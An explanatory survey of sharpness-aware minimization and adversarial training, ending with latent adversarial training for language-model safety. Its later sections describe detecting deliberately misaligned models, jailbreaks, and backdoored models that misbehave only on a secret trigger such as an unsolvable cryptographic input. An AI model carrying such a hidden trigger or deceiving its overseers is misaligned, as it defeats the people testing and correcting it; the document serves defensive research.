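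Springer and colleagues trace the effect to two changes in the update, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a network has an easy feature with value 2 and a hard one with value 0.5, its last layer adds them with weights of 1 each, and the right answer is yes. The score is 2.5 and the error is 0.076. Perturbing only the last layer in the uphill direction, with ρ = 0.5, reduces the easy feature's weight more because its value is larger. The weights fall to 0.51 for the easy feature and 0.88 for the hard one, and the error rises to 0.187.

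The signal that trains each feature is the error times that feature's last-layer weight. This signal grows from 0.076 to 0.096 for the easy feature and from 0.076 to 0.164 for the hard one. So an example the network already classified correctly regains influence on training, and most of the increase goes to the feature the network had learned less well.

This is compatible with the finding that SAM lowers feature rank, because rank counts directions of variation regardless of what they represent. A network could drop many redundant directions and still represent both the bird and the background more clearly.

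### Wrong labels

SAM's gains can reach tens of percentage points when many training labels are wrong. A network usually fits correct labels first, because they follow shared patterns, and memorises the wrong ones later. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) point out in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* that accuracy then peaks long before the training loss converges. The flatness of the final minimum can't explain such an early peak.

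Part of the explanation could be the same change in how much each example counts. In the previous section's three-example logistic regression, C, which the model got wrong, fell from 74% of the total error to 67% when each example received its own perturbation. This helps if C's label is wrong. Baek and colleagues prove that, in linear models, single-example SAM gives correctly labelled examples more weight in this way.

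Removing the reweighting from SAM in deep networks did not visibly reduce accuracy. The paper concludes that the benefit comes from how the perturbation changes the outputs' sensitivity to the weights. In a network with two linear layers, this change in sensitivity acts like a penalty on the activations and on the last layer's weights. Adding such penalties directly to real networks recovered much of the benefit without computing SAM's second gradient.

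### Why language models gained less

A gradient multiplies the error in the model's outputs by the sensitivity of those outputs to the weights. SAM computes both at the shifted weights. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) measured how much each factor contributes to the difference between SAM's gradient and the ordinary one in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*. They call the errors' contribution the logit part, after logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. They call the sensitivities' contribution the functional part.

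The logit and functional parts were similar in size for most of training in image transformers, but in language models the logit part was far larger after the first few steps. The two parts also tended to point in opposing directions, so following the logit part could undo progress on the functional part.

The logit part is a problem because it responds to curvature that a model can reduce just by becoming more confident. For a choice between two words, that curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This product falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, whether or not the model has chosen the right word.

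As a remedy, Singh and colleagues propose Functional SAM, which uses the sensitivities at w + ε but keeps the errors at w. It needs as much computation as SAM. Its update is not the gradient of the loss at any single set of weights, but the perturbed-descent inequality still covers it because the argument works for any update close enough to g0. They also tried preconditioning, which rescales ε with the running statistics that AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, uses to rescale its steps.

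The table gives the loss on held-out web text, with longer training for larger models.

| Weights, excluding word embeddings | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Preconditioned Functional SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
| 42.5 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 |
| 117.9 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | Failed | Failed | 2.61 |

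Plain SAM was worse than AdamW at every size where it finished. In the largest model, both plain SAM and preconditioned SAM failed numerically. Gradually raising the radius fixed this in a shorter run of 10,000 steps, where SAM matched AdamW's 3.08 and preconditioned Functional SAM reached 3.05. The gains are much larger than the differences between random seeds, but in the table above they shrink from 0.06 for the smallest model to 0.02 for the two largest.

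The comparison also gives every method the same number of steps, although Functional SAM needs twice as much computation per step as AdamW. For the 117.9-million-weight model, AdamW's loss fell from 3.28 after 10,000 steps to 3.12 on the longer schedule, which used at least 1.8 times as much text. That gain is several times larger than Functional SAM's advantage on either schedule, so AdamW would probably reach a lower loss at equal computation. The results so far support Functional SAM's explanation of SAM's problem convincingly, but they don't show that it is a better way to train large models.

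The sharpness of the smallest model in the table supports the diagnosis.

| Method | Held-out loss | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.6 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional SAM | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

SAM's largest eigenvalue was by far the lowest, but its loss was the worst. The trace is a better guide to loss, but it is still lower for SAM than for AdamW, which had the better loss.

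On images, SAM seems to have the opposite effect on confidence. Tan, Zhou and colleagues found that an image classifier's average confidence was well above its accuracy after ordinary training, but closely matched it after SAM (*Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, 2025). Their explanation is that the perturbation lowers the probability of the right answer, for a single example from p to at most p × e^(−ρ‖g0‖/2). Training on the perturbed loss then acts like a reward for less extreme predictions.

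Their proof requires that the loss never curve downwards more strongly than ‖g0‖/ρ along the perturbation, the same threshold at which SAM's update can start to point uphill. The two results don't strictly conflict, because they concern different data and models. Singh and colleagues' argument also shows only that a model could lower its sharpness by becoming overconfident. Comparing confidence with accuracy in SAM-trained language models would directly test whether they become overconfident.

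### Why robust image classifiers lose accuracy

Input perturbations change which solution training prefers even in a linear model. If the model predicts w · x and the attack can move x by a distance ρ, the worst squared loss is

½(|w · x − y| + ρ‖w‖)²

Training on worst-case perturbations penalises large weights even when the model fits the clean data perfectly. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, shows that for high-dimensional Gaussian data, this training behaves much like ordinary least squares with a penalty on squared weights. The penalty's strength and the effective learning rate change during training. If training converges, the final weights are those of an ordinary penalised regression.

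A real classifier loses accuracy for at least two reasons. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes one that more data wouldn't remove, where accuracy and robustness require different features. For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1, one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and 100 weak features each equal 0.3 times the label plus random noise with standard deviation 1. The average of the weak features has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so an accurate classifier relies on them. But an attack that can shift every feature by 0.6 reverses the sign of the average and reduces accuracy to 0.1%. The strong feature keeps its sign under the same attack, so a classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

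The other reason is limited data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that extra examples can lower accuracy even when their labels are correct and a model exists that is both accurate and robust.

Suppose the true rule is y = 2x₁, x₂ is irrelevant, and training picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data. With a single example at (0, 0), the learned weights are (0, 0). Adding a perturbed copy at (1, 1), with its correct label of 2, changes the weights to (1, 1). If x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 10, the average squared error on new data rises from 4 to 11, because the model now relies on x₂. More data would correct this mistake, so Raghunathan and colleagues label additional images with an ordinary model and include them in the robust training.

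Training on perturbed images can also raise accuracy on clean ones. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which trains on clean and perturbed images together but keeps separate batch-normalization statistics for each. The two kinds of image produce activations with different averages and spreads, so shared statistics would suit neither well. After training, the network uses only the statistics for clean images. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a strong image classifier at the time, by 0.7 percentage points. Unlike standard adversarial training, AdvProp keeps the loss on clean images in the objective, so the network can learn from perturbed images without having to give up features that work only on clean ones.

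### Telling a helpful shift from a harmful one

A shift in bias helps if the solutions it favours work well on the data the model is later used on, which neither training loss nor sharpness can establish. For a language model, the basic check is its held-out loss at equal computation, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. If sharpness falls while held-out loss rises, as it did with plain SAM, training has probably flattened the loss in a way that doesn't improve the model.

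Average accuracy could hide some harm. A training method that keeps a model from fitting wrong labels may also keep it from fitting correct labels on rare examples, since both conflict with the common pattern. A developer could test this by deliberately mislabelling some training examples and tracking them separately from a set of rare but correctly labelled ones. SAM should keep the model from memorising the wrong labels without lowering its accuracy on new examples of the rare kind. Balanced probes like those of Springer and colleagues can show whether the model has learned a second feature or only relied more heavily on the easy one.

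When a robust image classifier has lower clean accuracy than an ordinarily trained one, enlarging the training set can help identify the cause. If the gap narrows, limited data was probably responsible. A gap that persists suggests that the attack removes features the classifier needs, and the choice between robust and ordinary training then depends on how likely such attacks are.

### Looking for misalignment in flatness

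Researchers have also tried to use flatness to spot misaligned models. EleutherAI, a research group, developed a way to estimate a model's local volume, roughly how much of the space of all weights gives similar behaviour. Its researchers thought a secretly strategising model might change its behaviour more when its weights shift, and so have a smaller volume.

They tested this on POSER, a benchmark that includes deliberately misaligned models, by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the outputs changed. On average, the misaligned models' outputs changed slightly less than the aligned models' did, the reverse of what the researchers expected, and the measure separated the two groups poorly. Random noise in the activations did separate them, as the benchmark's creators had found. The two results still differed when the researchers restricted the weight noise to the same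 layer as the activation noise.

Local volume was no better at flagging unusual inputs. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random unusual input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Treating a small volume as suspicious scored 0.380, and the reverse rule would reach only 0.62. A more elaborate version scored 0.572, while the best method based on activations scored 0.762. EleutherAI has no plans to continue this work. Its tests used random weight noise, so a worst-case shift might reveal more, but these results give no evidence that flatness can replace a test of alignment.

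## How large should the neighbourhood be, and how should it be measured?

A radius that suits one network can be far too large for another that computes the same function, because weights can change size without changing the outputs. Researchers therefore tie the size of the perturbation to the size of the weights, and some also change the radius during training. Most of these rules have improved results in at least one setting, but few comparisons show whether the rule itself helped or just produced a better radius.

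### The same network at a different scale

A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged, so an input ten times larger gives an output ten times larger. Multiplying the weights and biases of one layer by 10 and dividing the weights of the next layer by 10 therefore leaves the network's output the same. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this symmetry to build ReLU networks that compute the same function at arbitrarily sharper minima.

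The smallest example is a model that applies two weights in sequence and predicts w₁w₂x. With x = 1 and a target of 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and every pair of weights whose product is 1 gives the same model, with zero loss.

| Weights | Ordinary loss | Worst loss, shift of length 0.1 | Worst loss, relative shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| (3, 1/3) | 0 | 0.046 | 0.011 |
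| (10, 0.1) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.011 |

With a fixed radius, the last model looks almost 50 times as sharp as the first. A shift of 0.1 changes a weight of 10 by 1%, but it doubles a weight of 0.1.

The last column uses the remedy of Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, which measures each weight's shift relative to the weight itself:

(ε₁/w₁)² + (ε₂/w₂)² + … ≤ ρ²

Rescaling now multiplies a weight and its allowed shift by the same factor, so the worst loss stays the same. To find the best shift under this limit, write each εᵢ as |wᵢ|uᵢ. The limit on u is then an ordinary radius, and the argument behind SAM's uphill step gives

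εᵢ = ρ wᵢ² gᵢ / √(w₁²g₁² + w₂²g₂² + …)

where gᵢ is the entry of g0 for that weight. On the two-weight bowl at (3, 1), where g0 is (3, 4), this shift is proportional to (27, 4). Adaptive SAM (ASAM) therefore moves w₁ almost seven times as far as w₂, while SAM moves w₂ further. In practice ASAM adds a small constant to each |wᵢ|, since a weight of zero could otherwise never move.

Kwon and colleagues trained networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout, and compared sharpness with the gap between training and test performance. The rank correlation was 0.17 for ordinary sharpness and 0.64 for the adaptive version. But Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues studied larger collections of models and found no reliable link, even with a measure that corrects for rescaling.

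ASAM's accuracy varies a good deal between research groups. The table compares results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 from four papers, including *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (Müller, Vlaar and colleagues, 2023) and *Stabilizing Sharpness-Aware Minimization Through A Simple Renormalization Strategy* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Results from | Ordinary training | SAM | ASAM |
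|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 80.71% | 83.11% | 83.67% |
| *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* | 81.55% | 83.42% | 83.63% |
| *One Size Does Not Fit All* | not given | 84.64% | 83.88% |
| Tan and colleagues | 80.42% | 83.23% | 81.34% |

The choice of radius probably explains some of the disagreement. ASAM's ρ is on a different scale from SAM's because most weights are much smaller than 1. Tan and colleagues searched from 0.5 to 2 for ASAM and from 0.05 to 0.2 for SAM, while *One Size Does Not Fit All* used a single value of 1, taken from earlier work. Measuring the shift relative to the weights solves the rescaling problem, but a developer still has to find a good ρ.

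### A separate limit for each layer

A less strict remedy gives each layer a limit proportional to the size of its weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced this in adversarial training on images:

‖ε for layer l‖ ≤ γ × ‖weights of layer l‖

where γ is the same fraction for every layer. Each step first attacks the images, then finds the weight shift that most raises the loss on the attacked images. It computes the gradient with both shifts in place and applies it to the unperturbed weights.

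Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) addresses robust overfitting, in which a model resists attacks on its training images much better than attacks on new ones. After 200 epochs of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network was robust on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. AWP narrowed this gap and improved robustness when added to several adversarial training methods.

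Among the methods without AWP, stopping training around epoch 100 gave the flattest loss around the weights and the smallest gap, but not the best test robustness. At that point, the model was robust on only about 60% of its training images.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) varied the size of the weight shift. Small shifts slightly raised the best robustness a model reached during training, and large ones lowered it. The paper's explanation is that resisting weight shifts uses capacity the network could otherwise use to resist attacks. It also attributes most of AWP's gain to a reduction in robust overfitting, which would make the right γ depend on how badly a model overfits.

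Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change AWP's limit, but rescaling a single unit, by multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, does. Neither changes ASAM's limit. Yet when Müller and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it reached 78.14% accuracy with a rule that scales shifts by the size of each layer, compared with 77.65% for both ASAM and SAM. This suggests that accuracy doesn't depend mainly on removing the effect of rescaling.

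### Which layers need to move?

Müller and colleagues also tried perturbing only the normalization layers. These layers rescale the activations, then multiply them by one learned weight and add another. These learned weights typically make up about 0.1% of the network's weights.

| Network and data | No perturbation | SAM, all layers | SAM, normalization layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.71% | 83.11% | 84.19% |
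| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 64.37% | 66.58% | 69.13% |
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet | 66.89% | 71.47% | 71.37% |

Perturbing other small subsets of weights didn't work nearly as well. Leaving the normalization layers unperturbed badly hurt some versions of ASAM, while other methods kept their accuracy but needed a larger radius. Müller and colleagues infer that when all layers share one radius, the normalization weights don't move far enough. Networks trained by perturbing only the normalization weights were also less flat than those trained with full SAM, which is further evidence that flatness doesn't fully explain SAM's gains. Perturbing fewer weights saves little time by itself, since backpropagation must still pass through most of the network to reach the early normalization layers.

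The network's width also affects how a shared radius divides between layers. In *μP²*, Haas, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this under μP, a scheme that sets each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to width, so that the best learning rate for a small model also suits a large one.

In a network of width n, the last layer's gradient has about n entries of constant size, so its length grows as √n. A hidden layer's gradient has n² entries of size about 1/n, so its length stays constant. SAM scales the whole gradient to length ρ, so in a wide network most of the perturbation is in the last layer. Increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 makes a hidden layer's perturbation ten times smaller relative to the last layer's.

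Haas and colleagues prove that no single radius can fix this. If the radius shrinks more slowly than 1/√n as the network's width n grows, the outputs grow without limit. If it shrinks faster, SAM turns into ordinary training, and at exactly 1/√n, SAM perturbs only the last layer. Their method, μP², scales the radius differently with width for each kind of layer, so that every layer's perturbation keeps affecting the output.

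In a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the best combination of learning rate and radius then stayed the same across widths. With a single radius, the best combination changed with width, and at width 4,096 SAM did not consistently beat ordinary training. A developer can therefore tune ρ on a narrow model and train the wide one only once.

Pruning, which permanently removes weights, also changes the effect of a given radius. In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) multiply ρ by 1/√(1 − s) when a fraction s of the weights is gone. At 90% sparsity, this makes the radius 3.2 times as large, and each remaining weight moves about ten times as far as in the full network. The average shift stays constant if removed weights count as zeros. Ueno and colleagues report better accuracy on corrupted images at 80–90% sparsity, so the larger shifts seem to be useful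 there.

### Changing the radius as the gradient changes

The rules described so far adjust ρ to the network. Other rules adjust it to the current gradient, and two methods from 2026 do this in opposite ways.

Loss-equated SAM (LE-SAM), the method in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, fixes the expected rise in the loss. To first order SAM raises the loss by ρ‖g0‖, so a rise of σ requires

ρ = σ / ‖g0‖

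The radius grows as the gradient shrinks. To keep it from becoming very large, some of the paper's runs cap it and reduce σ to zero towards the end of training.

Curvature-aware adaptive perturbation (CAP-SAM), from *One Size Does Not Fit All*, multiplies the radius ρ by 1.001 if the gradient is at least as long as in the previous step, and divides it by 1.001 otherwise. The aim is a large radius in sharp regions and a small one near a flat minimum. Adly and Le's clipped rule also shrinks the radius as the gradient shrinks, but only once the gradient is short.

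The table shows the length of the shift for three gradient lengths. The LE-SAM settings come from its CIFAR runs, before any reduction of σ. The other settings are illustrative.

| Rule | ‖g0‖ = 2 | ‖g0‖ = 0.5 | ‖g0‖ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Unnormalized SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Clipped SAM, ρ = 0.2, θ = 0.8, C = 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| LE-SAM, σ = 0.35, cap of 0.4 | 0.175 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
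| LE-SAM, σ = 0.3, no cap | 0.15 | 0.6 | 6 |
| CAP-SAM | depends on earlier steps | depends on earlier steps | depends on earlier steps |

CAP-SAM has no fixed values because it counts how often the gradient grows or shrinks and ignores by how much. If the gradient's length goes from 2 to 0.05, then to 0.06 and 0.07, the radius falls once and rises twice, so it ends slightly larger even though the gradient is almost 30 times shorter. Even if the gradient shrinks on 60% of 1,000 steps, the radius falls by only 18%.

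Both methods beat SAM in their own experiments.

| Network and data | SAM | LE-SAM | SAM | CAP-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.17% | 81.51% | 80.52% | 81.10% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 83.42% | 84.91% | 84.64% | 85.10% |
| PyramidNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 84.46% | 85.91% | 85.60% | 86.49% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.70% | 77.41% | 77.45% | 77.65% |

Each method should be compared with the SAM column to its left. The CAP-SAM experiments on CIFAR-100 also blanked out a square in each training image, which probably improved their SAM baseline. Adly and Le didn't test the clipped rule on image classifiers, so it has no comparable results.

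### Why opposite rules can both work

The rules are less opposed in practice than in their formulas. With σ = 0.35 and a cap of 0.4, LE-SAM uses a constant radius whenever the gradient is shorter than 0.875. In the ResNet-18 runs, σ later goes to zero, so the radius eventually shrinks too. CAP-SAM changes its radius slowly, and when successive batches are noisy, rises and falls in the gradient's length may nearly cancel out.

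The two methods may also correct different faults in SAM. LE-SAM's final networks had a lower largest eigenvalue and trace than SAM's, so LE-SAM may have corrected for too little flattening. CAP-SAM reached a lower training loss than SAM, which suggests that SAM's fixed radius hindered fitting the data. Either change could improve accuracy over a SAM baseline that wasn't ideal.

In exchange, LE-SAM allows much larger gradient errors. Without a cap, the bound on its relative gradient error is Cσ/‖g0‖², so halving the gradient norm quadruples the bound. But large errors need not hurt accuracy, since the WideResNet and PyramidNet runs gained about 1.5 points without the cap or the final reduction in σ.

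The baselines are another possible reason. CAP-SAM's average gain on CIFAR-100, over four base methods and four networks, was 1.14 points. Much of this came from ASAM, which gained 2.8 points on average, compared with about 0.6 for the other three methods. But fixed-radius ASAM used ρ = 1, while the adaptive version started at 0.2. A smaller fixed radius might have produced some of that gain. The ImageNet comparison is fairer because the fixed radii were tuned and the adaptive runs started from the same values. The average gain over five test sets there was 0.31 points.

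A developer could separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the radius by recording the radius at every step of an adaptive run, then training a new network on the same schedule with different random batches. If the new network does equally well, the benefit comes from the schedule rather than from responding to each gradient. A schedule based only on time can help, as Jacobson and colleagues found when they ramped the radius up from zero.

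### Correcting the gradient instead

A developer can also keep the radius and change the update. The simplest correction mixes the two gradients:

λg1 + (1 − λ)g0

The mixture differs from g0 by λ(g1 − g0), so its relative gradient error is exactly λ times SAM's. With λ = ½, an error of 1.6 becomes 0.8, and a small enough step is again certain to lower the ordinary loss. But to first order, g1 − g0 is proportional to the radius ρ, so halving λ has about the same effect as halving ρ. Mixing is therefore useful mainly when ρ is too large for that approximation to hold.

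A λ above 1 exaggerates SAM's correction. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* tested values from 1.5 to 1.6 in a variant called LE-SAM+. LE-SAM+ raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by another 0.50, 0.15 and 0.28 points on the three networks above. It also lowered σ from 0.3–0.35 to 0.15–0.25, so the two changes partly offset each other.

Zhuang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training*, object that SAM can prefer the sharper of two minima. SAM lowers the sum of the ordinary loss and the sharpness, so it prefers a minimum with an ordinary loss of 0.1 and a sharpness of 0.5 to one with 0.4 and 0.3. They argue that the flatter one should generalize better. It isn't obvious that SAM's preference is a mistake, since the sharper minimum has both the lower ordinary loss and the lower worst-case loss.

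Their method, GSAM, splits g0 into a part parallel to g1 and a part at right angles to it, and subtracts some of the latter:

update direction = g1 − α × (the part of g0 at right angles to g1)

To first order, the subtraction leaves the loss at the perturbed weights unchanged and raises the ordinary loss, so the gap between them narrows. On the two-weight bowl with ρ = 0.5, g0 is (3, 4), g1 is (3.3, 5.6), and the part of g0 at right angles to g1 is (0.48, −0.28). With α = 0.3, the update direction becomes (3.16, 5.68), which leans further towards the more curved direction. This moves the update further away from g0, although *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* describes GSAM as discarding a component that conflicts with ordinary descent.

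GSAM gained most on networks other than standard image classifiers. On ImageNet, a vision transformer did 3.2 points better with GSAM than with SAM, and 5.4 points better than with AdamW. For an MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with simpler layers, the gains were 1.2 and 11.1 points. GSAM also lowers ρ along with the learning rate, so these gains may not come from its correction alone. *One Size Does Not Fit All* reports 77.37% accuracy for a ResNet-50 with GSAM and 77.45% with SAM, so the correction doesn't help every network.

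Tan and colleagues leave the direction of g1 alone and change only its length. Their method, Stable SAM (SSAM), updates with

(‖g0‖ / ‖g1‖) × g1

The rescaled gradient has the same length as g0, so its relative error depends only on the angle between g0 and g1. The error is twice the sine of half that angle, which is below 1 for angles under 60°. On the bowl with ρ = 10, SAM's relative error was 6.5 although the angle was only 23°, and its step raised the ordinary loss from 6.5 to 15.7. Rescaling cuts the error to 0.4, and the same step lowers the loss to 4.7.

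Rescaling a gradient can't correct its direction. If SAM's shift crosses the crest of a saddle, g1 points back towards the saddle. SSAM avoids most such cases because Tan and colleagues combine it with the unnormalized shift ρg0, which becomes small near a saddle. With this smaller shift, g1 usually has the right direction but is too short, and rescaling restores its length.

The stability experiments used two small ResNets, trained with ρ = 1 and learning rates from 0.01 to 3.16. At high learning rates, SAM failed to converge, while SSAM kept training. At low learning rates, SAM reached a lower training loss, which is consistent with its longer gradients speeding up training. With ordinary settings, accuracy depended on the kind of network.

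| Network, ImageNet | Ordinary training | SAM | Unnormalized SAM | SSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.09% | 77.81% | 77.82% | 77.89% |
| Vision transformer, larger patches | 65.42% | 67.42% | 69.98% | 71.15% |
| Vision transformer, smaller patches | 72.25% | 73.81% | 76.88% | 77.41% |

For the transformers, dropping SAM's normalization helped more than rescaling g1. All the SAM runs on transformers used ρ = 0.2, so a different radius might have narrowed the difference.

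Tan and colleagues also trained a language model with about 124 million weights. Unnormalized SAM reached a lower validation loss than AdamW, and SSAM reached the lowest of the three. They ran each method only once, and the SAM runs took 16 days instead of 8, so the result doesn't show an advantage at equal computation. By contrast, plain SAM did worse than AdamW in the experiments by Singh and colleagues.

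### Setting limits for inputs

Developers who train image models against attacks usually set the radius to the size of the attacks the model has to withstand, such as 8/255 per pixel. But using the full radius for every image from the start may make training too hard, especially on images the model barely classifies correctly.

Friendly adversarial training stops the search soon after the model first misclassifies the image. If a shift of 3/255 is enough to cause an error, training uses an image close to that point instead of continuing to 8/255. An image that the model classifies confidently may still get the full shift. In effect, each example has its own radius, which grows as the model becomes more robust on that example. Training may therefore leave out the strongest attacks on the examples where the model is weakest, so the final test has to use the full limit.

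TRADES keeps the full search but changes the loss. As *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* sets it out, the loss for an image x with label y is

loss on x + β × max KL(prediction for x, prediction for x + δ)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the second set of probabilities differs from the first. The search therefore looks for the shift that changes the prediction most, whether or not the prediction was right. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The clean loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so the total is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6. Standard adversarial training would use only the loss on the attacked image, which is 0.51.

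Because the clean loss stays in the objective, β sets the balance between accuracy and robustness without changing the radius. A related method, MART, trains on the attacked image's label and multiplies the divergence by 1 minus the clean probability of the right answer. An image with a probability of 0.2 then gets eight times the penalty weight of one with 0.9. This is almost the reverse of friendly adversarial training, which uses weaker perturbations for images the model is more likely to misclassify.

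Radii can also differ by class. A model tends to move its decision boundary into the region of rare classes, so Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, give those classes a larger radius in training. Suppose a rare class centres on −1 and a common one on +1, an attack shifts each centre towards the other, and the boundary lies halfway between the shifted centres. Shifting both by 0.4 leaves the boundary at 0. Shifting the rare class by 0.6 and the common one by 0.2 puts the centres at −0.4 and +0.8, so the boundary moves to 0.2 and the rare class gains room.

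Zhang and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with strong and weak features like those Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues described. If a class's radius lies between the typical sizes of the weak and strong features, training shifts weight from the weak features to the strong ones. With a larger radius, the attack could reverse the strong features too, which limits how far the radius can compensate for a lack of data. Zhang and colleagues also report better robustness and balance between classes on unbalanced image datasets.

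### A procedure for choosing the radius

A fixed radius is the sensible starting point for weight perturbations. Values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 cover most of the settings in the image experiments above, but the range depends on the network. On ImageNet, Zhuang and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 0.05 for ResNets and from 0.05 to 0.6 for transformers and Mixers. ASAM needs a separate range, roughly 0.5 to 2. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the search should extend past it.

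The sweep should also include ordinary training with the same total computation, which usually means twice as many steps. It needs at least two learning rates, because a larger ρ often makes g1, and so the step, longer. The number of examples that share a perturbation has to stay fixed, since smaller groups change what SAM penalises. Held-out data should determine the final choice, with a separate test set for reporting.

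Useful quantities to log during training are the ordinary loss, the loss at w + ε, the lengths of g0 and g1, the relative gradient error and the cosine between the two gradients. SAM computes both gradients anyway, so the extra work is small. Repeating the measurements on one large, fixed batch every few hundred steps is worthwhile because batch gradients are noisy near a minimum.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
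|---|---|---|
| Error near 0 and held-out results no better than ordinary training | ρ is too small | Double ρ |
| Error above 1, positive cosine, ordinary loss jumping up and down | The step is too long | Lower the learning rate or rescale g1 |
| Cosine often negative and ordinary loss stuck | ρ reaches past a crest | Halve ρ or clip it |
| g1 very short in the early epochs and weights barely moving | ρ is too large at the start | Ramp ρ up from zero |
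| Sharpness falling while held-out loss rises | ρ is too large, or the flattening isn't useful | Lower ρ, then try perturbing other layers |

No single reading in the table is enough to decide whether the gradient needs correction. A small relative gradient error can still matter over thousands of steps, and a relative error above 1 may need no correction if the cosine is positive and the loss keeps falling.

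The difference between the predicted and actual rise in the loss also helps in choosing the radius. On the two-weight bowl with ρ = 0.5, curvature accounts for 13% of the actual rise. If that share stays close to zero throughout training, the rise mostly reflects the gradient's length, and a larger radius may be worth trying. If the actual rise is far below the prediction, the loss curves downwards along the shift, and a larger radius could make the update increase the loss.

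For input perturbations, a developer should keep the perturbation limit used in testing fixed while tuning β, the stopping rule or the class radii. Otherwise a gain in clean accuracy may only reflect an easier test. For each setting, the developer should measure clean accuracy and accuracy under a multi-step attack, broken down by class. If training uses a one-step attack, the developer should run the multi-step attack about every hundred batches to catch catastrophic overfitting.

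An adaptive rule is worth adding once a fixed radius works and there is a problem in the log that the rule could fix. It should get no more tuning runs than the fixed radius did, because the gains in many of these comparisons are so small that trying a few extra settings could produce them.

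## What happens when a language model's activations are perturbed for safety?

Perturbing a language model's activations during safety training makes it better at refusing disguised harmful requests. It can also remove hidden harmful behaviour that ordinary safety training leaves in place. The main side effect is that the model refuses more harmless requests, sometimes many more. The perturbed activations may also be ones that no real prompt could produce.

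### Why perturb activations instead of prompts?

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of such requests paired with refusals. The model can still fail on prompts unlike those in training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained the model to show only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Developers can't test every possible prompt. They also can't use a gradient search to adjust text smoothly, as they can with pixels, because text consists of separate words.

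Relaxed adversarial training is one way around this. A developer looks for more general evidence that the model can fail, instead of looking for an input that makes it fail. Casper and colleagues credit the idea to 2019 posts by the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger.

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed a concrete version in which the search changes the model's activations. A model might behave badly only when its prompt contains the solution to a cryptographic problem nobody can solve, so no tester could write that prompt. But if some activation inside the model turns on the bad behaviour, a search over activations can trigger it without solving the problem.

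The search needs limits, because a large enough change to the last layer can force any model to output any word. Jermyn suggested leaving the last few layers alone, changing at most about 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. A commenter on the post pointed out that if the switch turns on only at a very large value, capped changes can't flip it directly, and finding the right combination of small changes in earlier layers may be as hard as finding the input.

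Jermyn also thought the method would have to start early in training, since it can't make a model safe once the model has learned to deceive robustly.

### Untargeted latent adversarial training

Casper and colleagues turned the idea into a training objective. Let f be the layers up to the one under attack, g the remaining layers and y the desired output for an input x. Latent adversarial training (LAT) then solves

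minimise over w: the sum over examples of max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

The search is untargeted, so any output other than the desired one counts as a success. Casper and colleagues also clipped the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch, to keep them out of parts of activation space the model never uses. They wanted the model to cope with prompts that developers hadn't foreseen, not to stop an attacker who can edit activations.

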